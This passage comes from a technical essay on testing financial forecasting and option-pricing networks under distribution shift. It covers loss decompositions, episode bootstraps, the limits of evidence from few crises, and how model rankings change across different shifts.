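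Forecasting isn't always much harder in a crisis. Brownlees, Engle and Kelly (2011), in *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, found that one-day-ahead forecasts approximated volatility well even in the 2008 crisis. If a network failed badly at the same task, the difficulty of the market would not explain the failure.

Subtracting the attainable loss can change which model looks best. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two estimates, 0.3 and 0.6. In one setting the outcome is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best possible estimate has a squared error of 0.25. The estimate of 0.3 has losses of 0.04 and 0.29, and the estimate of 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. The estimate of 0.6 looks better when the two are compared by their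 worst loss, although it is far off in the setting where accuracy was possible. The estimate of 0.3 looks better when they are compared by their largest excess over the lower loss in each setting, which is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6.

Agarwal and Zhang also show how the subtraction can mislead. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.50 in calm markets and 0.90 in a crisis, while model B has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. A third model is perfect in calm markets and useless in a crisis, which makes the attainable loss in calm markets zero. A's largest excess is then 0.50 and B's is 0.51, so A ranks higher, although B is far better in a crisis and almost as good in calm markets. The tester should report both the raw loss and the attainable loss.

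### Splitting the gap by cause

The shift gap can also be divided according to what changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing losses on inputs that are common in both datasets. Suppose the training period has 80% quiet days and 20% uneasy ones, while the crisis has 50% uneasy days and 50% wild ones. The network's average loss is 0.1 on quiet days and 0.3 on uneasy days in the training period. In the crisis it is 0.4 on uneasy days and 0.9 on wild ones. The average loss therefore rises from 0.14 to 0.65, and the rise of 0.51 has three parts:

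- The shared days are harder than the average training day, which adds 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16.
- The loss on the shared days is higher in the crisis, which adds 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.
- The crisis also contains wild days that the network never saw in training, which adds 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25.

In practice, days don't divide cleanly into three groups, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and give the most weight to the examples it can't place confidently. If the last part is the largest, more examples of the new conditions should help most. A large middle part suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but it can also mean that outcomes have become noisier for the same inputs. The tester still needs the attainable loss to distinguish between these two explanations.

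### How the mix of regimes changes the average

The identity in Poudel, which links the rise in average loss to the change in crisis share, follows directly from the formula for the average. With a calm loss of L₀, a crisis loss of L₁ and a crisis share that changes from π in training to π′ in use, the two averages are

(1 − π) · L₀ + π · L₁ and (1 − π′) · L₀ + π′ · L₁.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (π − π′) · L₀ + (π′ − π) · L₁, so

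change in average loss = (π′ − π) · (L₁ − L₀).

If the loss is 0.10 in calm periods and 0.40 in crises, raising the crisis share from 5% to 30% raises the average loss from 0.115 to 0.190. The identity gives the same increase, since the change in crisis share times the difference between the two losses is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075.

The identity assumes that both losses stay the same. If the next crisis is worse, with a loss of 0.60, the average loss rises to 0.250. The new mix accounts for 0.075 of the increase and the worse crisis for 0.060.

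Poudel suggests closing the gap by adjusting the mix in the training data rather than switching to another model. But the loss can be high even when the gap is zero. If crises made up 30% of both periods, the average loss would be 0.190 in both, and the crisis loss would still be 0.40. Changing the training mix helps only if the network then learns to do better in crises.

Before a crisis, nobody knows L₁. For models that predict categories, Poudel therefore limits the difference between the two error rates by

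|L₁ − L₀| ≤ D + λ.

D measures how easily a classifier can tell calm inputs from crisis inputs. If a is the average of its accuracy on calm days and its accuracy on crisis days, the estimate of D is 2a − 1, which is zero for guessing and one for perfect separation. λ is the lowest sum of calm and crisis error rates that any single model of the chosen type can reach.

This limit is often too loose to be useful. With D = 0.93, the value Poudel found for real markets, and λ = 0, the increase in the example could be as large as 0.25 × 0.93 = 0.23, three times the actual figure. When predicting whether a stock index will rise or fall the next day, even the best model is wrong almost half the time in both regimes, so λ is close to 1. The limit is then about 1.9, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

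### The test on ten share indices

Poudel tested these ideas on ten share indices from 2000 to 2025. A hidden Markov model labelled each day as calm or crisis based on daily returns and 20-day volatility. Poudel trained five types of model, including a small neural network, on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. The ten indices provided 84 of these ten-year windows in total.

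For each window, Poudel calculated a penalty, |π′ − π| · D, and compared it with the size of the gap in average loss. The rank correlation of 0.73 mentioned earlier was calculated using the crisis share that later occurred. With training data alone, the correlation was 0.08 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.27), so it could easily be zero.

The correlation of 0.73 partly results from how the gap was calculated. Poudel calculated L₀ and L₁ from the two test years, then took the difference between the identity's two averages as the gap. The gap is therefore |π′ − π| · |L₁ − L₀|, which contains the same change in crisis share as the penalty. D hardly varied between windows, so their ranking by penalty depends almost entirely on that change. If the loss difference were unrelated to the change in share, and both varied equally in proportional terms (two independent lognormal variables with the same spread),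 the rank correlation would still be about 0.69.

Poudel also reports a perfect correlation between the gap and the identity's prediction. Algebra guarantees this for any data, because both sides are computed from the same four numbers. A real test would compare the prediction with the loss measured in the test years minus the loss on held-out data from the training years. The match could then be imperfect, because the losses within each regime may change between the two periods.

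The high value of D, which corresponds to a classifier that is right about 96.5% of the time, has a similar problem. The labels came from returns and recent volatility, and the classifier's inputs were past returns and recent volatility. This overlap weakens Poudel's conclusion that crises are easy to recognise in hindsight. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes the general mistake, known as double dipping, of using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) demonstrates it by sorting pure noise into groups, whose averages then differ substantially.

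The same thing happens with volatility. If daily returns are independent and always have the same standard deviation, their 20-day volatility still varies by about 16% by chance. A tester could label the days with above-median volatility "crisis", and a classifier that received the 20-day volatility would recover those labels perfectly, even though the market had only one regime. Real volatility stays high or low for long spells, so Poudel's regimes are probably real, but the high accuracy doesn't prove that, or that a network's loss differs between them. Labels from another source, such as the dates of recessions or bank failures, would make a better test.

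The failure of the training-only version should also be interpreted with care. That version replaced the future crisis share with the chance that a calm day is followed by a crisis day. If that chance is 1% and a crisis day has a 5% chance of being followed by a calm one, crises make up 0.01/0.06, or about 17%, of days in the long run. The penalty would then compare 1% with a training share of about 17%, so it would mostly measure how many crisis days the training data contained. An estimate of the long-run share would be more sensible, but it would usually be close to the training share and so predict almost no change. Poudel's conclusion that the future mix is hard to forecast from training data is therefore reasonable, although this test was not a good one.

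### Why days in one crisis count for less

Losses on neighbouring days of a crash tend to be high or low together. Suppose a test has three crises of 20 days each, and the losses on any two days of the same crisis have a correlation of 0.5. The average over the 60 days is then about as precise as an average over

60 / (1 + 19 · 0.5) = 5.7

independent days. Longer crises would hardly help, because with three crises this figure can never exceed 3/0.5 = 6.

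Poudel estimates the amount of independent information in a history by cutting it into blocks long enough for the market to forget its earlier regime. If p is the daily chance of entering a crisis and q the chance of leaving one, the influence of today's regime shrinks by a factor of 1 − (p + q) each day. For n days, the block length is

b = ln(n · C) / (p + q), rounded up, where C = (p + q) / min(p, q).

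With 2,000 days, p = 1% and q = 5%, C is 0.06/0.01 = 6. The block length is ln(12,000)/0.06 = 156.5, which rounds up to 157 days. The 2,000 days therefore contain only 12 full, nearly independent blocks.

The block count is cautious because it requires the remaining dependence between blocks to be below 1 in 2,000, but it can overstate how much information a history contains about crises. If the chance of entering a crisis is 0.1% a day, the same formula gives eight blocks, yet 2,000 days would contain only about two crises, and most of the blocks would be entirely calm. The number of separate crises is therefore a better guide than the block count to how much evidence there is about the crisis loss.

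Poudel treats the 84 windows as independent and reports a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.73. But the ten indices cover the same years, and four of them are American, so a crash like the one in 2020 appears in all ten. If the indices moved together perfectly, there would be only about nine independent windows, and a standard approximation would give an interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.94. The correct width is somewhere between these two.

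### Resampling whole episodes

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result. Drawing single days would treat them as independent, so the tester should draw whole episodes. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) compared the two methods in a simple simulated task where the true distribution of errors was known. Drawing whole episodes reproduced that distribution closely, while drawing single steps gave a badly wrong one.

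The procedure for a trading or pricing network has four steps:

1. Score the network and the baseline on the same days and subtract one loss from the other. Much of the market's randomness affects both and cancels out.
2. Average the differences within each crisis.
3. Draw as many crises as the test contains, with replacement, and average their results.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

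This works well when there are many episodes. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) resamples 13,111 simulated runs instead of the 21,146 extreme events within them. A tester with a market simulator can generate a similar number of crises. Training the network with ten random seeds doesn't add crises, because all ten networks are tested on the same ones.

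If a long history has no clearly separate episodes, the tester can draw blocks of consecutive days. *Training on the Future* (2026), which uses this method for general forecasts, warns that the range comes out too narrow if the dependence lasts longer than a block. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) uses blocks of 12 months and repeats the calculation with 6, 24 and 36. It presents the results as descriptive ranges rather than true 95% intervals because future markets may differ from past ones.

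The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasts, has the same weakness. It divides the average difference in loss by a standard error that allows for some correlation between days. For a test of one-day forecasts over 2,000 days, the rule in *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* would allow for correlation between days up to seven days apart. If the differences stay correlated through a crisis of several weeks, the standard error is too small.

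The tester must also decide whether to weight each day or each crisis equally. If one crisis lasts 150 days and two others last 25 each, the long one gets 75% of the weight in an average over days. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, describes a simulation in which half of the data came from a single group. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time. The guide recommends recalculating the result with each group left out in turn, which here would show how much the result depends on any one crisis.

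### What three crises can establish

Suppose a network's average loss exceeded the baseline's by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three crises. The average excess is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.3/√3 = 0.17. With only three values, the standard deviation itself is very uncertain, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual two. The interval runs from −0.25 to 1.25, which includes zero, so the network could still be as good as the baseline.

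The episode bootstrap gives a misleadingly clear answer here. It can only resample the three crises it has, so its averages can't fall outside 0.2 to 0.8, which is also its 95% range. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) similarly warns that its own intervals from five datasets were narrow because the datasets gave similar results, which isn't evidence of a large effective sample.

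The wider interval assumes that the three results are independent and roughly normal. They don't need to be equally variable, as *Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (2021) explains, so a long crisis and a short one can each count as one value. But the calculation also assumes that these crises and the next one come from the same population, and a banking crisis and a pandemic may have too little in common for that.

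Counting only which method won each crisis requires fewer assumptions but more crises. If the network and the baseline were equally good, the network would have a 1/8 (12.5%) chance of losing all three crises. It would take five losses in five crises to bring that chance below 5%.

Three crises can still show a large and consistent difference. If the excess losses were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, the 95% interval would run from 1.25 to 1.75. A single crisis can refute a claim that the network's error always stays below some limit.

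Three crises are too few to establish that a network is safe. Even if a network passed all three, its chance of failing in a crisis could still be as high as 63%, because a network with that failure rate would pass three in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%, the network would have to pass 29 independent crises without a failure.

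## How the verdict depends on the test distribution chosen

Crises differ, but the figure of 29 crises is based on the assumption that they all test a network in the same way. A network can pass one shifted test and fail another. Which of two networks does better can also depend on the shift, so a tester who runs only one shifted test may choose the wrong network.

### Two call networks and three shifts

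Suppose Network A receives the strike and an estimate of volatility calculated from recent returns, while Network B receives only the strike. Both train on one-year calls with volatilities from 0.1 to 0.3, in markets steady enough for the estimate to be correct. Network A learns the Black–Scholes price exactly within that range and extrapolates in a straight line above 0.3. Network B can at best return each strike's average price over the training volatilities.

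The estimate lags when volatility changes suddenly, which creates three shifts. In a long crisis, volatility has been at 0.4 for weeks and the estimate has caught up. At the onset of a crisis, volatility has just jumped to 0.4 but the estimate is still 0.2. In the recovery, volatility has fallen back to 0.2 but the estimate is still 0.4. The table gives the average absolute error for calls with strikes of 80, 100 and 120.

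| Test set | True volatility | Estimate | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.1–0.3 | Correct | 0.00 | 1.44 |
| Long crisis | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 6.57 |
| Onset | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.71 | 6.57 |
| Recovery | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.60 | 0.14 |

With the tolerance of 0.50 from the volatility sweep, Network A passes the long-crisis test and fails the other two shifted tests. Network B passes only the recovery test. The volatility estimate makes Network A accurate once a crisis has lasted for some time, but also makes it overprice calls after the crisis ends.

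### Reversals on market data

Zhong (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting*, found a reversal of this kind in forecasts of next-day volatility for six exchange-traded funds from 2017 to 2025. The table shows the median QLIKE loss of three models. The GRU is a small neural network that processes a sequence of past days, GARCH-t is a GARCH model that allows for extreme returns, and HAR-RV is a regression on past daily, weekly and monthly volatility.

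| Model | All days | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.459 | 0.236 | 0.126 | 1.001 |
| GARCH-t | 0.569 | 0.946 | 0.457 | 0.288 |
| HAR-RV | 0.360 | 0.445 | 0.138 | 0.457 |

The GRU was the best of the three models on days of low and medium volatility and the worst on days of high volatility. GARCH-t showed the reverse pattern. HAR-RV had the lowest loss over all days, although it was not the best in any single volatility group.

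Part of the reversal may come from how Zhong grouped the days, because the groups depend on realised volatility, which the models were forecasting. A model that always forecast high could do well in the high-volatility group and badly in the low-volatility one. GARCH-t seems to have forecast high, since its loss from forecasts that were too low was less than half the GRU's.

Knowing about a reversal doesn't make it easy to exploit. Zhong also tried a simple rule that used GARCH-t when the VIX was above 20 and the GRU otherwise. Its loss over all days was 0.401, lower than either model's alone but higher than HAR-RV's.

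The verdict also depends on which crisis the test set covers. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compares two versions of a network that forecasts the distribution of stock returns. One outputs a single normal distribution and the other a mixture of several. At a horizon of six periods, the mixture improved the score by 9.0% in the 1970s and 6.9% during COVID. At a horizon of one period, it made the score about 5% worse in both the dot-com bust and the 2008 crisis. A tester with only the 2008 data could have rejected a change that helped in other crises.

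Methods designed for changing regimes can also do worse than standard ones in a particular crisis. *Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods* (2025) reports that a model that switches between hidden regimes was slightly less accurate than the standard version during the COVID period. By contrast, *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (2026) reports that a network with a similar aim ranked stocks by future volatility better than a simpler network did, and that its lead was 6.7 times as large in the COVID crisis as over the full sample.

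### Measuring the severity of a shift

Testers often want to measure the size of a shift so they can compare test sets or decide which changes to investigate first. Three measures are common. Suppose the training volatilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the test volatilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8.

For a single variable, the Wasserstein distance is simply the average gap between the two samples after sorting each from lowest to highest. The gaps here are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.3. The general formula is

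W₁ = ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) and G⁻¹(u) are the values below which a fraction u of each distribution lies.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the shares of the two samples at or below any one value. Two thirds of the training volatilities are at or below 0.2, but none of the test volatilities are, so the statistic is 0.67. If the highest test volatility were 8 instead of 0.8, the statistic would still be 0.67, but the Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.3 to 2.7.

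The third measure is the accuracy of a classifier like Poudel's, which is trained to tell the training set from the test set. A cut-off at 0.25 classifies two of the three training values and all three test values correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. A classifier can also use many inputs at once, so it can detect a change in how they move together, such as stocks and bonds falling on the same day. The other two measures miss such a change if they compare one input at a time.

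These measures can detect a shift and estimate its size well. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tested a related measure, maximum mean discrepancy, on artificial shifts in e-commerce data. The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the size of the strong shifts, detected 80% of them and raised false alarms 3% of the time. But a small shift can raise a model's error much more than a large one, which may not change it at all.

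In the call example, Network A's error can differ widely at the same Wasserstein distance between volatility inputs. Measured from an ordinary day on which the estimate is correctly 0.2, that distance is 0.2 in both the long crisis and the recovery, but the error is 0.12 in the long crisis and 6.60 in the recovery. At the onset, the distance is zero and the error is 6.71.

### An audit on road traffic

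Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether severity predicts damage for two pretrained forecasting networks, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which they used without further training. The data came from three networks of road traffic sensors, two recording speed and one recording the number of vehicles.

Three shifts were created for each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one group of sensors to another in a different area. The Wasserstein distance between the raw readings measures the severity of each shift, but it can be compared only within a dataset. The table shows how much the average absolute error changed.

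| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (speed) | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY (speed) | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD (vehicles) | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
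| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The error stayed about the same or fell on seven of the nine shifts. Chronos-2's error rose most, by 29%, on the LargeST-SD weekends, which had the smallest distance in that dataset. Nearly all of that increase came from Saturdays, when the error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. The off-peak shifts had the largest distance in every dataset, and both networks did better on all three.

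Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between severity and damage was −0.47 (p = 0.20), with an approximate 95% interval of −0.86 to 0.28. Nine shifts are too few to show that more severe shifts do less damage, but a strong positive relationship looks unlikely, at least for these networks and this data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was no better at predicting damage.

Some of the seven harmless results depend on how Bishi and colleagues ran the test. When they divided the sensors into a different number of areas, the shift to other sensors in LargeST-SD became harmful, leaving six harmless results. Few vehicles pass in off-peak hours, so even a forecast with a large percentage error has a small absolute error. On LargeST-SD, Chronos-2's absolute error in off-peak hours fell by 34%, but its relative error rose by 63%.

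Off-peak traffic is also easier to predict. When each network was compared with a simple historical average to allow for this, the correlation between severity and damage rose to 0.02, practically zero. The increase in error for the other sensors in METR-LA no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average's error increased even more. The weekend failure remained, and on LargeST-SD weekends the historical average beat both pretrained networks.

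Further training runs suggest that a missing regime can cause this kind of failure. Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet, a network designed for traffic, on two samples of equal size. Its average weekend error was 15.4 vehicles per 15 minutes when the sample included weekends and 29.3 when it contained only weekdays.

### Why a network can ignore a change of level

Chronos-2 rescales each window of past readings before making a forecast. It subtracts the window's mean m, divides by its standard deviation s, applies a network g, and then reverses the rescaling:

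f(x) = s · g((x − m)/s) + m.

Now add a constant b to every reading. The mean becomes m + b and the standard deviation stays the same, so the input to g is

((x + b) − (m + b))/s = (x − m)/s,

exactly as before. The forecast is therefore f(x) + b. If the true outcome y also rises by b, the error is

(f(x) + b) − (y + b) = f(x) − y,

which has not changed. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new readings is |b|, which can be as large as the tester likes. Similarly, multiplying all the readings and the outcome by a positive number a multiplies the error by a, so the error stays the same relative to the size of the readings' movements.

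For example, if a share price moves from around 100 to around 150 but its daily changes in dollars stay the same, the distance is 50 and such a network's error doesn't change. The call network doesn't rescale each new contract, so its error can change under such a shift.

This proof explains how a severe shift can be harmless, but it probably doesn't fully explain the traffic results. Bishi and colleagues also calculated the distance after rescaling each window, which removes changes of level and scale. The correlation with damage was still negative, at −0.56. A distance between sets of readings ignores their order in time and contains no information about how hard the next readings are to predict.

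### Comparisons across datasets

In an earlier study, *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that distance is a useful guide to performance. They trained forecasting networks on one dataset at a time and tested them on 30, covering subjects such as electricity, weather and web traffic. They reported correlations above 0.60 between distance and loss. But they highlighted the results for only two of the 30 training datasets, and acknowledged that the correlation was negative for some of the others.

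*DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, found a weaker relationship. It used 46 datasets and two networks, each with and without extra training on the target dataset. The average correlations for the Wasserstein distance in these four settings were 0.45, 0.36, 0.52 and 0.01. A different measure of distance was best in each setting. A learned combination of measures reached an average of 0.60, but learning it required error measurements from many other pairs of datasets, so a tester with three or four past crises couldn't calibrate one.

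Bishi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of study differ because separate datasets vary more in level and scale than conditions within one dataset do. That may be part of the reason, although Chen and colleagues had already rescaled every dataset to run from 0 to 1. Differences in difficulty may be another. If the datasets furthest from the training data are also the hardest to forecast, distance will correlate with loss even when the shift itself does no harm. Liu and colleagues say their correlations include this effect.

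### Severity and damage in markets

The nearest test on market data, in Sanderink's *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), used a model made of decision trees rather than a neural network. The model ranks up to 100 US stocks with links to AI, and Sanderink tested whether a high VIX could identify the days on which it ranked them badly. Each warning signal was scored by the chance that it is higher on a randomly chosen bad day than on a randomly chosen good day, so guessing would score 0.5. The VIX scored 0.45, while an index based on how well the model's recent rankings had turned out scored 0.72.

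The VIX was high in 2019 and in both halves of 2023, when the model was making money. The model failed in 2021 and 2024, and Sanderink says volatility gave no warning either time. This is doubtful for 2021, because Sanderink's earlier study, *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), gives an average VIX percentile of 96% for that year's meme-stock boom and counts the VIX as correct, though for the wrong reason. Over eight periods, the VIX gave the right signal in five and the model's own results in seven, which is a small difference for so few periods. Better warnings also didn't produce better returns. The version that stopped trading after poor results had a Sharpe ratio of 1.88, compared with 2.73 for the version that always traded.

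The direction of a change can matter as much as its size. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) shows that when the relation between signals and returns changes, a trading strategy's loss of profit depends on whether the change is in the same direction as the relation it learned. Suppose a model has learned that a signal x predicts a return of 0.2x and takes a position of 0.2x. If the average of x² is 1, the average profit is 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. If the true coefficient rises to 0.4, the profit doubles to 0.08. If the coefficient falls to zero, the profit also falls to zero. In both cases, the coefficient moves by 0.2 and the squared forecast error rises by 0.04.

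### Covariate shift and concept shift

Severity measures based only on inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the relation between the inputs and the answer changes but the joint distribution of the inputs stays exactly the same. Sanderink states this limitation as a theorem. Any score calculated from the inputs keeps the same distribution, so it exceeds any cut-off equally often before and after the change. A tester therefore needs outcomes to detect the shift. Sanderink illustrated this with small photographs. A score calculated from the images detected failures caused by blur and similar damage very well, at 0.955 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When Sanderink kept the images and changed the labels instead, the result was exactly 0.5.

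Tests of tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models that learn from a table of examples, also suggest that concept shift is harder to handle than covariate shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, TabPFN v2, with tree-based models and ordinary networks. Both TabPFN v2 and the tree-based XGBoost were more accurate on datasets with covariate shift than on those with concept shift. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. However, the two kinds of shift came from different datasets, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those datasets were.

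The order of the models also depended on the test. The table shows average ranks among seven models, where 1 is best.

| Test | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost (trees) | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting new categories | 1.8 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Missing or added inputs | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Shifted distributions | 4.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Different measures of accuracy | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

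TabPFN v2 and CatBoost have almost the same average rank but very different strengths. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. TabPFN v2 came first at detecting new categories, yet on three of the four datasets its score was between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing.

*Beyond IID* compared models on 142 datasets and found that the results also depended on how the data was split. Tabular foundation models did best on random splits and remained competitive when the test data came later than the training data. They fell behind trees and ordinary networks when the test data came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country.

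*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on voter turnout, lead levels in children's blood, and whether borrowers repaid credit secured on their homes. Performance generally fell under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. It fell most on the blood data, where the test set differed in household poverty, and least on the voting data, where it differed in region. In the credit data, the test set had a different share of borrowers who repaid. Because these are consumer loans rather than traded assets, the results are only weak evidence of how the models would perform in a market crash.

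### News features before and after a shock

Adding an input can help under one shift and hurt under another, as the volatility estimate did for Network A. *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) reports a possible case from trading. A language model scored each day's news and company filings for 21 large US stocks and funds on measures such as how positive the news was and how much it mattered. A trading network trained on 2023 and 2024 data received these scores along with prices. Yang compared it with a network that received only prices and with versions that also used economic data such as the VIX and interest rates.

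The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio over five random seeds. Tariff news shook the market in the first half of 2025, and the second half was calmer.

| Inputs | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 ± 0.62 | 0.81 ± 0.33 |
| Prices and news | −0.41 ± 0.69 | 1.00 ± 0.85 |
| Prices and economic data | −0.01 ± 0.36 | 1.10 ± 0.70 |
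| All three | −0.27 ± 0.28 | 1.04 ± 0.42 |

Yang concludes that the news features helped in the calm period but added noise after the shock. The averages fit this, but the evidence is weak. With five seeds, the difference between the first two rows is about one standard error in the first half of the year and half a standard error in the second. Yang finds no significant improvement over the prices-only network in either period, and estimates that a test of this size would detect a difference of 0.3 less than half the time. One seed of the prices-only network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 in the first half, although the average was almost zero. The test also covers only one shock.

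The features may also have failed for a simpler reason than a shock. Yang chose the language model's instructions by how well the resulting features predicted returns in January 2025. In February, the same instructions produced features with a slightly negative relation to returns, so the January result may have been partly luck.

### Whether matched performance predicts shifted performance

These reversals wouldn't matter when choosing a model if the best model on matched data were always the best on shifted data, and there is some evidence for this. Loza and colleagues found that models with better matched scores generally had better shifted scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), cited by Bishi and colleagues, found a strong correlation between the two across many network designs and amounts of training data, though it weakened in some cases.

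The traffic audit also found mostly stable rankings. Bishi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models ranked in the same order under both conditions minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. τ was at least 0.87 for eight of the nine shifts but only 0.33 for LargeST-SD weekends, where five of the 15 pairs formed by the six models swapped order. Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth, and a tester who chose it on weekday data would have done better on weekends with a historical average.

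In the credit data, two models with only moderate matched scores had the best shifted scores. But the matched ranking may have been partly chance, because all nine matched scores lay between 0.70 and 0.74, and a score from a test set of only 278 borrowers has a standard error of about 0.03. Zhong's results are a clearer exception. The GRU was best on low- and medium-volatility days, but its loss on high-volatility days was more than three times GARCH-t's.

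These results are compatible. A model that has learned little will usually do badly on both test sets, so scores on the two sets tend to correlate strongly across a wide range of models. Among models that are all accurate on matched data, the differences under shift depend more on how they extrapolate and which inputs they use. Matched performance is therefore a reasonable way to remove poor models, but not to choose among good ones. Even removing poor models this way can go wrong, because a tester who required a matched error below 0.50 would reject Network B, the better network in the recovery.

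### Reporting results from several shifts

A tester should choose several shifts before seeing any results, each representing a different way the network might fail. For the call network, these could be high volatility, a lagging estimate, jumps and a higher interest rate. The tester should also write down the exact definition of each shift, since changing the number of sensor areas reversed one of the traffic results. Bishi and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and reported those that were wrong. If more than one definition is reasonable, the tester can report the results for each.

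For each kind of shift, the tester should plot the error against severity. The horizontal axis should be something the tester controls, such as volatility, because very different shifts can have the same value on a general distance measure. This table shows Network A's error for the at-the-money call as the volatility estimate rises.

| Estimate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
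| Long crisis (estimate correct) | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Recovery (true volatility 0.2) | 0.00 | +3.95 | +7.90 | +11.84 | +15.79 |

The network receives the same inputs in both rows, so a single curve combining the rows would be meaningless. The plot should also include a reference method to show how much harder the test becomes. *CAST* (2026) plots the errors of stock forecasting models over five successive periods of about three years each. On one set of stocks, three models ended with 8 to 20 times their initial error, while others stayed about as accurate as they began. The paper divides each model's error by its starting value, which makes the growth easy to see but hides which models were more accurate, so a tester should also report the actual errors.

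When comparing several candidate models, the tester should also report Kendall's τ between their ranking on the matched test set and their ranking under each shift. A low value means the choice of model depends on the shift. The tester can resample whole episodes to check whether a change in the ranking could be due to chance.

A single average over all the shifts is a poor summary because it depends on which shifts the tester included. Averaged over the long crisis, the onset and the recovery, Network A's error is 4.48 and Network B's is 4.43, so Network B looks slightly better. If the tester counted the long crisis twice, the averages would be 3.39 and 4.96, and Network A would look much better. A bank that has to choose one network can weight the shifts by how often it expects each to occur. It should also publish the separate errors so that readers who expect a different mix can recalculate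 the average.
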